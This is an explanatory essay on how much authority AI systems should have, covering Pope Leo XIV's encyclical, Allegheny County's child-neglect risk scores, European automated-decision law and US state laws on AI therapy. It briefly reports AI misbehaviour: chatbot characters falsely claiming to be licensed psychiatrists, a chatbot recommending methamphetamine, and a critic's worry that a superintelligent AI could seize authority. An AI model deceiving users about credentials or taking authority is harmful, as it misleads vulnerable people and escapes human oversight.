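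The two positions are compatible, since an adviser could improve a person's decisions while weakening the person's ability to decide alone. An adviser could remind the father who found the vape that he claims to value his daughter's privacy, but it would give him no practice in seeing that she is frightened, not defiant, when she answers him. Much of moral skill is noticing such things before applying any principle, and a program that works from stated principles leaves that part out. Harcourt expects judgement to weaken through deference even where an uncritical "human in the loop" formally remains in charge, although he cites no evidence for this.

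### Mercy

In paragraph 102, Leo argues that people should not hand sensitive decisions to systems that do not understand compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that a person can change. *Antiqua et nova* quotes a longer version of this argument from Francis, who was writing about algorithms that judge people on data about their past, often collected secretly and contaminated by prejudice. He argued that nobody should use a person's past to deny them "the opportunity to change, grow, and contribute to society."

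Suppose a woman applies for a flat six years after falling behind on her rent during a divorce. Scoring software compares her with other people who have missed payments and ranks her low. A landlord who talks to her can find out what went wrong and decide to rent to her anyway. People don't need to be religious to see the value of that, and courts and public offices have long let officials make exceptions for similar reasons.

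Designers could meet part of the complaint, however, by making the software ignore old debts. American law already requires credit agencies to leave most unpaid debts out of their reports after seven years, so forgiveness can also be written into a rule that applies to everyone on the same terms. A language model could also read the woman's account of her divorce, which a simple score doesn't take into account.

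The argument is better if mercy means giving up a penalty or claim that one is entitled to enforce. The landlord can be merciful because the flat is his and he bears the risk. Software has no claim to give up, so when it waives a late fee, that is mercy only because someone entitled to the fee arranged it. This is a reason to give only people the power to make exceptions, but not to have a person make every decision.

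Human discretion also lets in bias. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment were more lenient toward the defendant who made the better impression. A landlord may likewise hear out applicants who remind him of his daughter and cut others short. Leo could answer that a system with no exceptions treats applicants equally only because it considers no one's circumstances. One compromise would be for software to apply the ordinary rule and for a person to make exceptions only in the applicant's favour, recording each one in writing so that others could check who was getting them.

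The Vatican sets different limits on AI for different decisions. *Antiqua et nova* asks only for caution in delegating judgments about people based on their past behaviour, but it insists that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI." It still welcomes AI that helps doctors with diagnosis, so AI may inform treatment decisions and perhaps recommend treatments. A doctor who approved every recommendation unread would technically follow the rule against delegation while leaving the decisions to AI.

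### Who answers for a mistake

In paragraphs 103 to 105, Leo complains that when a system excludes someone, nobody may answer for it. If a landlord's software excludes a woman, he can blame the software, and the company that made it can reply that he chose to rely on it, so she has no one to argue with. Leo wants responsibility "clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions.

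Andreas Matthias had described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People can fairly blame a machine's maker or operator only if that person could foresee what it would do and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, and blaming the machine itself makes no sense. So it can do harm that no one can fairly be blamed for. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer worked.

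John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator wrongs one of them in some way whichever she chooses, and she may carry the guilt for the rest of her life although nobody could have done better. People also look for someone to blame after a tragedy, often unfairly. Letting a machine make some of these choices would spare a person that guilt and blame.

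Few everyday exclusions involve a choice between two terrible options. When software turns down a tenant, somebody has decided how low a score was too low, and a gap in responsibility protects that person from a complaint he or she ought to hear. Even with the ventilator, doctors or officials would have to tell the machine what to prioritize, so much of the tragic choice would remain theirs.

The law could close part of the gap by making companies pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. *Antiqua et nova* makes a similar moral claim, that people who follow an AI's results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated." That gives the tenant someone to hold to account, but it could also leave a junior employee blamed for a system she had no way to check, which is the kind of unfairness Matthias had in mind. Harcourt ranks liability among the biggest problems in governing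 AI. But it is an institutional problem, so it justifies withholding authority from a machine only until someone accepts responsibility for the machine and can check what it does.

### Whose values

AI companies try to align their systems with human values. In paragraph 107, Leo asks who chooses those values and writes that a more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a ..." He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks behind these systems, and political involvement "capable of slowing things down." Religion News Service interprets this as a reference to companies such as Anthropic, which has written a "constitution" for its model Claude. At the launch, Olah acknowledged that commercial and geopolitical pressures on AI development can conflict with doing the right thing.

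Whether the father's chatbot tells him to respect his daughter's privacy or to search her room depends partly on what its developers think about teenagers. A grandmother's advice would also reflect her opinions, but she advises one family, while a popular chatbot may give the same advice to millions. This argument would still hold if machines turned out to have feelings and a conscience. It also applies at the lowest level of authority, where a system only informs, because the system still has to select what to mention.

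Paragraphs 68 to 72 offer subsidiarity as a principle for deciding who should choose. It holds that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well for itself, and it is also part of European Union law. Catholics have often invoked it against overbearing governments, but Leo writes that in the digital world the highest level is "not the State, but rather major economic and technological actors". First Things, though otherwise disappointed, calls this observation shrewd. On this principle, a school would decide how its AI tutor treats a pupil who cheats, and parents would decide whether an app may lock their daughter's phone.

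Harcourt doubts the call for shared standards. He argues that people can reach a consensus on something bad or trivial, and that disagreement about how to live may be good in itself. He sees more promise in an AI ecosystem where no set of voices drowns out the others than in a single code, whoever writes it. Local control also has dangers. A girl whose community sees no point in educating her may get better advice from a distant company's chatbot than from one her elders configured.

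It is also unclear who would make the companies give way. *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (Jacobin, 2026), a criticism from the left, contrasts Leo with Francis, who tried to strengthen labour unions and popular movements. Leo identifies the injustice, but according to the article, it is hard to find in his letter any organised force that could confront it.

### Children and schools

Leo discusses children and schools from about paragraph 142. He wants people, especially the young, to learn about AI, partly because he regards truth as essential to democracy. *Antiqua et nova*, which explains the Vatican's fears in more detail, warns that children who treat chatbots as people may come to treat other people as a means of getting something, and see their teachers as "mere dispensers of information". It adds that many AI systems supply answers when they could prompt pupils to find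 them, and that heavy use may erode the ability to do some things unaided. Schools can test this last prediction by having pupils work without AI.

The Vatican also claims that a teacher's physical presence creates a relationship that AI cannot replicate. This claim is partly about the nature of machines, since the Vatican holds that a program, unlike a teacher, cannot care whether a pupil learns. But part of it can be measured by comparing classes taught by people with classes taught by software. If pupils work harder for someone who would be sorry to see them fail, the comparison should show it.

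*Antiqua et nova* accepts AI in education within "an existing teacher-student relationship", where it can offer tailored support and immediate feedback. It adds that these benefits may matter most where educational resources are scarce. The two points are hard to combine because the places with the fewest resources often lack enough teachers. Without a chatbot, a child whose village has no one to teach mathematics may not learn any. The document explains what she would miss without a teacher, but it gives no reason to keep the chatbot from her.

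### Other criticism

Reviewers disagreed about how radical the encyclical was. Andrew Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, reports that the New York Times found it "disappointingly mild" while Forbes presented it as a warning of social collapse. Several complained about its length. UnHerd counted 40,000 words, about 3,500 of them summarizing earlier encyclicals, and Treviño thought it read like two encyclicals mashed together, one on war and one on human nature.

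Häggström's main objection is that Leo never discusses the possibility that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. The omission affects the case for limits, because all of Leo's proposals assume that people will still be able to withhold authority from machines. That assumption would fail if an AI could take authority without anyone delegating it.

Häggström also reports that AI very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical. He considers the evidence overwhelming and cites two short reports by other writers, one of which names Claude as the most likely assistant. If the reports are right, the Church's warning about companies choosing their models' values was written partly by one of those models. However, methods of detecting AI text make mistakes, and help with wording doesn't weaken an argument.

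## Risk scores in child protection

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a computer-generated score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Whether to send an investigator into a family's home is the kind of sensitive decision Leo XIV wants people to keep making, and in Allegheny they formally still do. Researchers have studied this tool, and others modelled on it, closely enough to show how much difference that human control makes.

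### From the phone call to the score

Suppose a teacher calls the county's hotline about a nine-year-old boy who keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The county may investigate or dismiss a report of possible neglect like this one, and it has that choice for about four in five reports. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the tool plays no part in those cases.

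According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), a call screener next checks the teacher's information against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household and looks up each name in the county's data warehouse. The tool then produces a score from 1 to 20. To build the first version, its developers searched about 800 items of administrative data on nearly 77,000 past referrals for the items that best predicted what later happened to the children.

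The data include earlier contact with child protection, use of public welfare, criminal records and behavioural health. If the boy's mother was once treated for an addiction at a public clinic, that may raise his score. A richer mother who paid for private treatment would probably have no such record.

The score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm". These outcomes differ because a judge may remove a child who would have been safe at home, and a child may be hurt without anyone in authority finding out.

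If the household's score is 14, the screener sees the number and weighs it alongside what the teacher said. If the score is 18 or higher and at least one child is under 16, the screen shows the words "high-risk protocol" with no number, and the software selects an investigation by default. For scores of 12 or lower, a "low-risk protocol" selects no investigation by default, but only if every child is at least seven, so it doesn't apply here because the little sister is younger. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they regularly do. An investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

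So the tool's authority varies from one family to the next. A score of 14 only informs the screener. Under the high-risk protocol, the tool comes close to making the decision itself, subject to a person's approval, because the boy's family will get a visit unless someone intervenes. The tool does not decide whether he goes into foster care, but an investigation is serious in itself. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes needless investigations as burdensome and often stigmatising.

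### When the scores were wrong

Keeping a person in charge protects families only if that person notices the tool's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a problem the machine failed to flag, as pilots sometimes do in highly automated cockpits. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make it worse, and Allegheny's screening office makes more than 80 decisions a day.

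After the Allegheny tool's launch, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this error to look for automation bias. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

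Screeners often recognized when a score was too low. When the score they saw was between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the families visited in this range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. At the time, the tool labelled its highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases with that label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake, so they discounted the mistaken labels somewhat. What the caller said may have justified some of the investigations in the mislabelled cases.

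De-Arteaga and her colleagues conclude that people can guard against a faulty score, and they point to conditions that probably helped. Screeners could still open the records that the software had misread, they had learned the job before the tool existed, and most of the errors were small. A screener hired today has never done the job without the tool. Researchers have studied whether overseers keep their skill, but more in doctors than in screeners.

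Later studies suggest that child-protection workers are more likely to disregard risk scores than to obey them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and considered extreme ones, but even then they seldom changed a decision to match. When their decisions differed from the scores, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context. However, Allegheny County DHS summarises interviews in which some of the county's screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also did not know which data it used.

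### Racial disparities

The county's critics worried most about race. According to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the Associated Press reported possible bias in the tool in 2022, and the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising it the following year. The county responded that the tool seemed to have reduced racial disparities and that staff made the final decisions.

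In a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and their colleagues compared the tool's scores with workers' decisions. The county then sent them corrected data, and they published new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. If staff had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, they would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children in discretionary referrals, a gap of about 18 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of about 7 points.

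This is good evidence against letting the tool decide alone. It is weaker evidence that the tool and the workers together made decisions fairer, because the gap was almost the same before the tool was introduced, at 7.8 points. The workers undid most of the disparity that the tool would have added.

The 2022 paper had found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also object to the comparison itself because it is based on how well workers predict foster care. A screener who sends help early enough to keep a child at home has done her job well, but her decision would count as a mistake.

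The county prefers a different study, by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers. It compared discretionary referrals with those that the tool did not affect and estimated that, among the highest-risk children, the tool cut the racial gap in investigations from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Stapleton and colleagues looked at raw rates for all discretionary referrals in the first two years, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

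The county also commissioned an evaluation from Stanford researchers, which it summarises in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). After the tool's introduction, staff investigated fewer low-risk families and more high-risk ones, and courts removed fewer children in the six months after an investigation. The summary reports that the racial gap narrowed in investigations, case openings and removals, but marks only the change in case openings as statistically significant. The county also changed other policies in those years, and the later period included the start of the pandemic, so the tool may not account for all of these changes.

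### Randomised trials

The best evidence comes from a Colorado trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to two groups, and screening teams could see risk scores for only one of them. The tool resembled Allegheny's, but it had no default decisions, and teams of about five people discussed each report.

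Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the child-protection agency does not control. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a drop of about 0.03 visits per child from an average of 0.17. The p-value was 0.068, so if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also fell slightly, with a p-value of 0.046, just under that threshold. Visits at which doctors explicitly recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change.

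The teams chose different children to investigate, but they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they did not achieve this by obeying the tool. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had seen a score, compared with 6% when teams had not. Teams that saw a score also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score reduced the time teams spent searching old records and left more time for the new allegation, which was not among the tool's inputs. They cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the family's history.

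The law did not allow the tool to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, investigating the highest-scoring 30% of children would have protected children no better than teams that had the scores did. It would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income families.

These results come from one county whose population is 92% white, and only 170 children in the trial were Black. In an early draft, Grimon and Mills reported that the tool had significantly narrowed disparities in children's health. They have since found an error in the test they used, and they say in the February 2026 version of their paper that the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Allegheny's summary of the research still marks the earlier result as significant.

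A second trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, tested risk scores at a later stage, when supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Showing supervisors a score led to more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. New reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial disparities widened.

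The increase in placements is harder to interpret than the fall in injuries in Colorado. Jason Baron has explained that a high score in Northampton means the child is very likely to be removed from home within two years. If showing that prediction to supervisors leads to more removals, the tool helps make its own predictions come true, whether or not those children needed to be removed. Fewer new reports may mean that the children were safer, but children in foster care also no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

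The effect may not last outside a trial. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county where a technical problem let staff see scores only in morning meetings. They compared mornings with afternoons across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Scores made staff somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families, but not higher-risk ones, and this effect faded with time. Vaithianathan led the development of Allegheny's tool.

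### The spread of such tools since 2022

A survey by the American Civil Liberties Union, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021, but few went ahead. Oregon dropped its screening tool in 2022 amid concern about bias. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reported that only four of the states represented at a federal meeting with child-welfare agencies in December 2025 had counties that used such models. The article also described a United Nations report that criticised the use of data and surveillance to identify families for investigation. More than three-quarters of American children who enter foster care do so because of alleged neglect, and the report argued that the underlying problem is often poverty.

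Allegheny still uses its tool, and in 2026 the federal government began to promote such tools. In March the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which oversees federal child-welfare funding, argued in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that predictive models are more accurate and consistent than the questionnaires most agencies fill in by hand. In August ACF awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, for three-year pilots. Some will score hotline calls, while others will use predictions to choose foster placements or cut paperwork.

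StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* quotes ACF's head, Alex Adams, who stressed that the pilots concern "decision support, not decision making". Allegheny had given much the same assurance when journalists raised the possibility of bias.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks such assurances can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, because experiments show that they follow bad advice, override good advice and introduce biases of their own. He also argues that by promising that a person will catch the errors, the policies let an agency adopt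 a tool it could not otherwise defend, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little control over the tool.

The Allegheny evidence counts against the first part of his argument, at least as a general rule. Screeners there caught many wrong scores, and the Colorado teams did better with a score than without one. But both groups had other good information, and those in Colorado also had colleagues to argue with. An agency could cut its screening team to one hurried person and still describe its system as having human oversight.

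The second part holds up better. A screener can overrule the score for the hungry boy, but she cannot change what the score predicts or stop it from counting his mother's visits to a public clinic. Officials and developers made those choices before the teacher called, so the screener's having the last word does not answer an objection to them.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. He would let the public review the justification and the evidence before the agency starts using the tool. The Colorado trial is close to the kind of evidence he wants. Allegheny commissioned an ethical review and outside evaluations, but most of the research on how its screeners use the scores was done after it began using them on families.

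Defenders of the tools reply that a system without scores also harms children, and that its failures are harder to see. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop that hotline screeners rely heavily on intuition and that intuition is not good at this task. Her department says that before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The tool itself supplied those risk ratings, so using the figures to defend it is partly circular.

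The Colorado trial avoids that problem because it used hospital records. When teams worked without scores, the children they chose not to investigate but whom the tool would have rated 20 later suffered well above the average level of harm. When teams had scores, uninvestigated children rated 20 suffered close to the average level. Grimon and Mills also calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. A county that refuses to use a score is responsible for such children too.

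This reply supports showing scores to people who are free to disregard them. It gives much less support to default decisions like Allegheny's. The Colorado tool had no such defaults, and Grimon and Mills found that forcing teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would probably have added little.

### The law in Europe

The United States has no general law on automated decisions like the European Union's. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

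The word "solely" seems to exclude most risk scores, because a person usually makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which then declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no remedy, because the bank did not know how the score worked.

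If the hungry boy lived in Germany, Article 22 would be more likely to protect his mother the more closely officials followed the score. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. Allegheny's staff dismissed about a third of the cases that the early tool marked as mandatory, so a court might not find that they drew strongly on it. But a mother whose screener hesitated and then followed the score could fall outside Article 22, even though the score had determined the outcome.

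The EU's AI Act instead regulates the oversight itself. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. It also requires those people to remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors, so Green's objection applies to it too. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and decisions about essential public benefits and services, but does not name child-protection screening. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

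The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. An organisation may now let a machine make most significant decisions alone if it tells the people affected and lets them object, contest the decision and have a person review it. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A tool like Allegheny's would probably fall under that rule because it uses behavioural health data, while a score based only on past referrals and benefit claims might not.

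For most decisions, British law now provides for human review only after the machine has decided, and only if someone asks. That may be enough for a man whose loan application fails, since he knows about the refusal and has reason to complain. In child protection, it would do little about the mistake people fear most, which is dismissing a report about a child who is being neglected. The family often never learns that anyone made a report, and a young child will not ask for a review.

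## State laws that reserve therapy for licensed people

The European rules on automated decisions mostly let a machine take part and let people challenge the result. Several American states are stricter about psychotherapy and forbid companies to offer it unless a licensed person conducts it. They did not need a new kind of regulator, because states already license therapists.

Several other states copied Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The act passed both chambers of the Illinois General Assembly without a dissenting vote and took effect in August 2025, according to *AI ‘therapy’ will soon be outlawed here* (Miller, 2025). In announcing it, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR, 2025) cited a chatbot that had recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict.

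### What the Illinois Act forbids

The Act's main rule bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health." Licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors and music therapists, but not physicians, so the Act's limits on how professionals use AI do not seem to bind psychiatrists.

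Those limits forbid a licensed professional to let AI do any of four things:

1. make therapeutic decisions independently;
2. communicate therapeutically with clients;
3. produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

The bans on independent decisions and unapproved plans limit AI's authority. AI may recommend a treatment, or draft a whole plan subject to the therapist's approval, but it may not decide alone. The bans on conversation and on detecting emotions go further, because they apply even when AI only provides information. A therapist whose chatbot explained a coping strategy to a client between sessions would be breaking the law, even though the chatbot decided nothing.

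Illinois law counts "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress as therapeutic communication if it happens in a clinical or professional setting and is meant to address a mental health concern. The law therefore covers the therapeutic relationship as well as the decisions made within it.

Therapists may still use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and analysing anonymised data on clients' progress. They remain fully responsible for the results. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and get written consent before using it for supplementary support. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

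The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A priest can therefore counsel a grieving widow without a licence, and a recovering alcoholic can help someone who has just stopped drinking. A chatbot could not qualify as a peer, because the Act defines peer support as provided by people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction.

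These exemptions make it hard to defend the Act purely as protection from unqualified help, since a priest may know nothing about depression. A defender can say that people understand what a priest is, and that the exemption covers only counselling that is openly religious and not presented as therapy. But a company could be just as open about a chatbot, and the self-help exemption may allow this, depending on how the regulator interprets it.

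Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10,000. IDFPR sets the amount after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The Act does not penalise people who seek help from AI.

### How the Act applies to three products

A company that sells a chatbot as an "AI therapist" to people in Illinois plainly breaks the main rule. If it renames the product a "wellness companion" and adds a disclaimer, the law can be read either way. The new label makes thechatbot look like self-help, but it may still be providing a service meant to improve someone's mental health. The Daily Herald raised this question soon after the Act passed. Mario Treto Jr., who heads IDFPR, declined to discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

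The Act is even harder to apply to a general chatbot. Suppose a woman panicking about her job asks ChatGPT how to calm down. She is nobody's client and is not in a clinical setting, so the rules on therapeutic communication don't apply, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover her conversation, even if it goes on for months and resembles therapy in every way except what it is called. One could argue that the reply is a service that improves her mental health, but that reading would make a great many ordinary conversations illegal.

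A note-taking tool is legal if the therapist obtains consent and takes responsibility for the notes. If the tool also analyses the client's voice and adds that he sounded depressed, it is detecting a mental state, which the Act forbids even if the therapist would have checked the remark. The same software could lawfully draft his treatment plan for her to approve. Allowing the more consequential task while forbidding the smaller one is odd, although a therapist may find a draft plan easier to question than an automated finding that a client sounded depressed.

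### How other states differ

Nevada's law took effect a month before the Illinois Act. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app company, describes the law's two main rules for AI providers. Providers may not state or imply that a system is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, and they may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The second rule covers a purpose-built therapy app whatever its label, but probably not ChatGPT. Fines can reach $15,000.

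Nevada also forbids schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. A pupil who tells a school that his stepfather hits him needs an adult who can act on it, and he did not choose the school's software the way an adult might choose an app. But the ban does not provide counsellors, and in a school without one, he may instead ask a chatbot on his phone, which has no connection to anyone who could help him.

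Utah permits mental health chatbots and regulates how companies run them. According to Moen, a chatbot there must disclose that it is AI before a user's first use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target advertising. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence.

Tennessee's law forbids anyone to advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one, with a penalty of $5,000. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) has a similar but weaker rule that an operator may not knowingly program a chatbot to say explicitly that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. The bill also requires a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services and has separate rules for minors. These provisions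 apply from July 2027.

Nebraska's definition of a chatbot excludes services "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic". A company whose app discusses only anxiety might argue that the app is exempt. If courts agreed, the bill would cover general chatbots but not some of the products most likely to be passed off as therapists.

Maine followed Illinois more closely. Its law, which took effect in July 2026, reserves therapy for licensed people. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a client whose session is recorded must also be told how the AI tool will store the data, whether the data will be used for training and when they will be deleted. Amy Kuhn, who sponsored the bill, told legislators that the tasks reserved for licensed professionals depend on their "training, experience, judgment, and ethical decision making", according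 to the Sun Journal.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195*, in force since August 2026, restricts what professionals may let AI do and what anyone may claim about an AI product. It is often described as a ban on AI therapy, but it is narrower than that. A company may not suggest that its chatbot provides psychotherapy, is equivalent to a licensed therapist, or gives users' data protection comparable to therapist-client confidentiality. The last rule addresses a real risk, since people tell chatbots things they would expect a therapist to keep secret.

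Unlike Illinois, Colorado lets AI talk with a client if the therapist takes part at the same time, but reading the transcript afterwards is not enough. Colorado also exempts journaling, coaching and other self-help tools if they disclose that they cannot replace clinical care and do not diagnose or treat mental disorders. Products authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a separate exemption with the same conditions, so an app the FDA had cleared to treat depression would seem not to qualify.

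The number of states with such laws depends on which laws are counted. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in November. Moen counted six in October, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Only five of these states (Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont) clearly forbid companies to offer AI therapy without a professional. Tennessee and Colorado mainly restrict what companies can claim, as Nebraska will from next year.

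Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Missouri's legislature sent its governor a bill that included a ban. Missouri is not on Ruder's list, however. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

### Enforcement so far

Illinois relies on complaints to enforce the Act, and no fines or court challenges seem to have been reported. The Act still led a therapy app called Ash to block users in the state until it was clear what the law required, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*.

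The closest thing to a court test is a lawsuit that Pennsylvania filed in May 2026 under an older law. The state sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. It alleges that some characters claimed to be licensed psychiatrists, and that one gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself is practising medicine without a licence. No court had ruled on that claim when Manatt Health reviewed the case in mid-2026.

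If Pennsylvania wins, other states may be able to stop the most blatant impostors without a new law. A loss would make laws like Tennessee's more useful. Companies might also challenge the new laws on free-speech grounds. Elon Musk's xAI made that argument, among others, against a different Colorado law, on AI discrimination, and the legislature narrowed it soon afterwards.

### What the trials and tests found

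The best-known evidence that a chatbot can treat people comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), which tested Therabot, a program built at Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to get access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

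On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, scores fell over four weeks by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users with depression and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The differences between the groups were large (Cohen's d of about 0.85 to 0.90). Anxiety and concerns about weight and eating also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with a human therapist.

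Comparing Therabot with a waiting list may make its results look better than a tougher comparison would, because some people on the list may put off helping themselves until their turn comes. The trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist or better than six hours with a well-written workbook.

Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. A research team can manage 13 corrections among 106 people, but at the same rate a million users would need more than 120,000. Michael Heinz, who led the trial with Nicholas Jacobson, said when the results came out that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

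In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested what can go wrong without such monitoring. They gave language models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked, for example, how willing the model would be to work closely with the person described. The models showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression. A patient who senses such stigma in a therapist may stop going to therapy.

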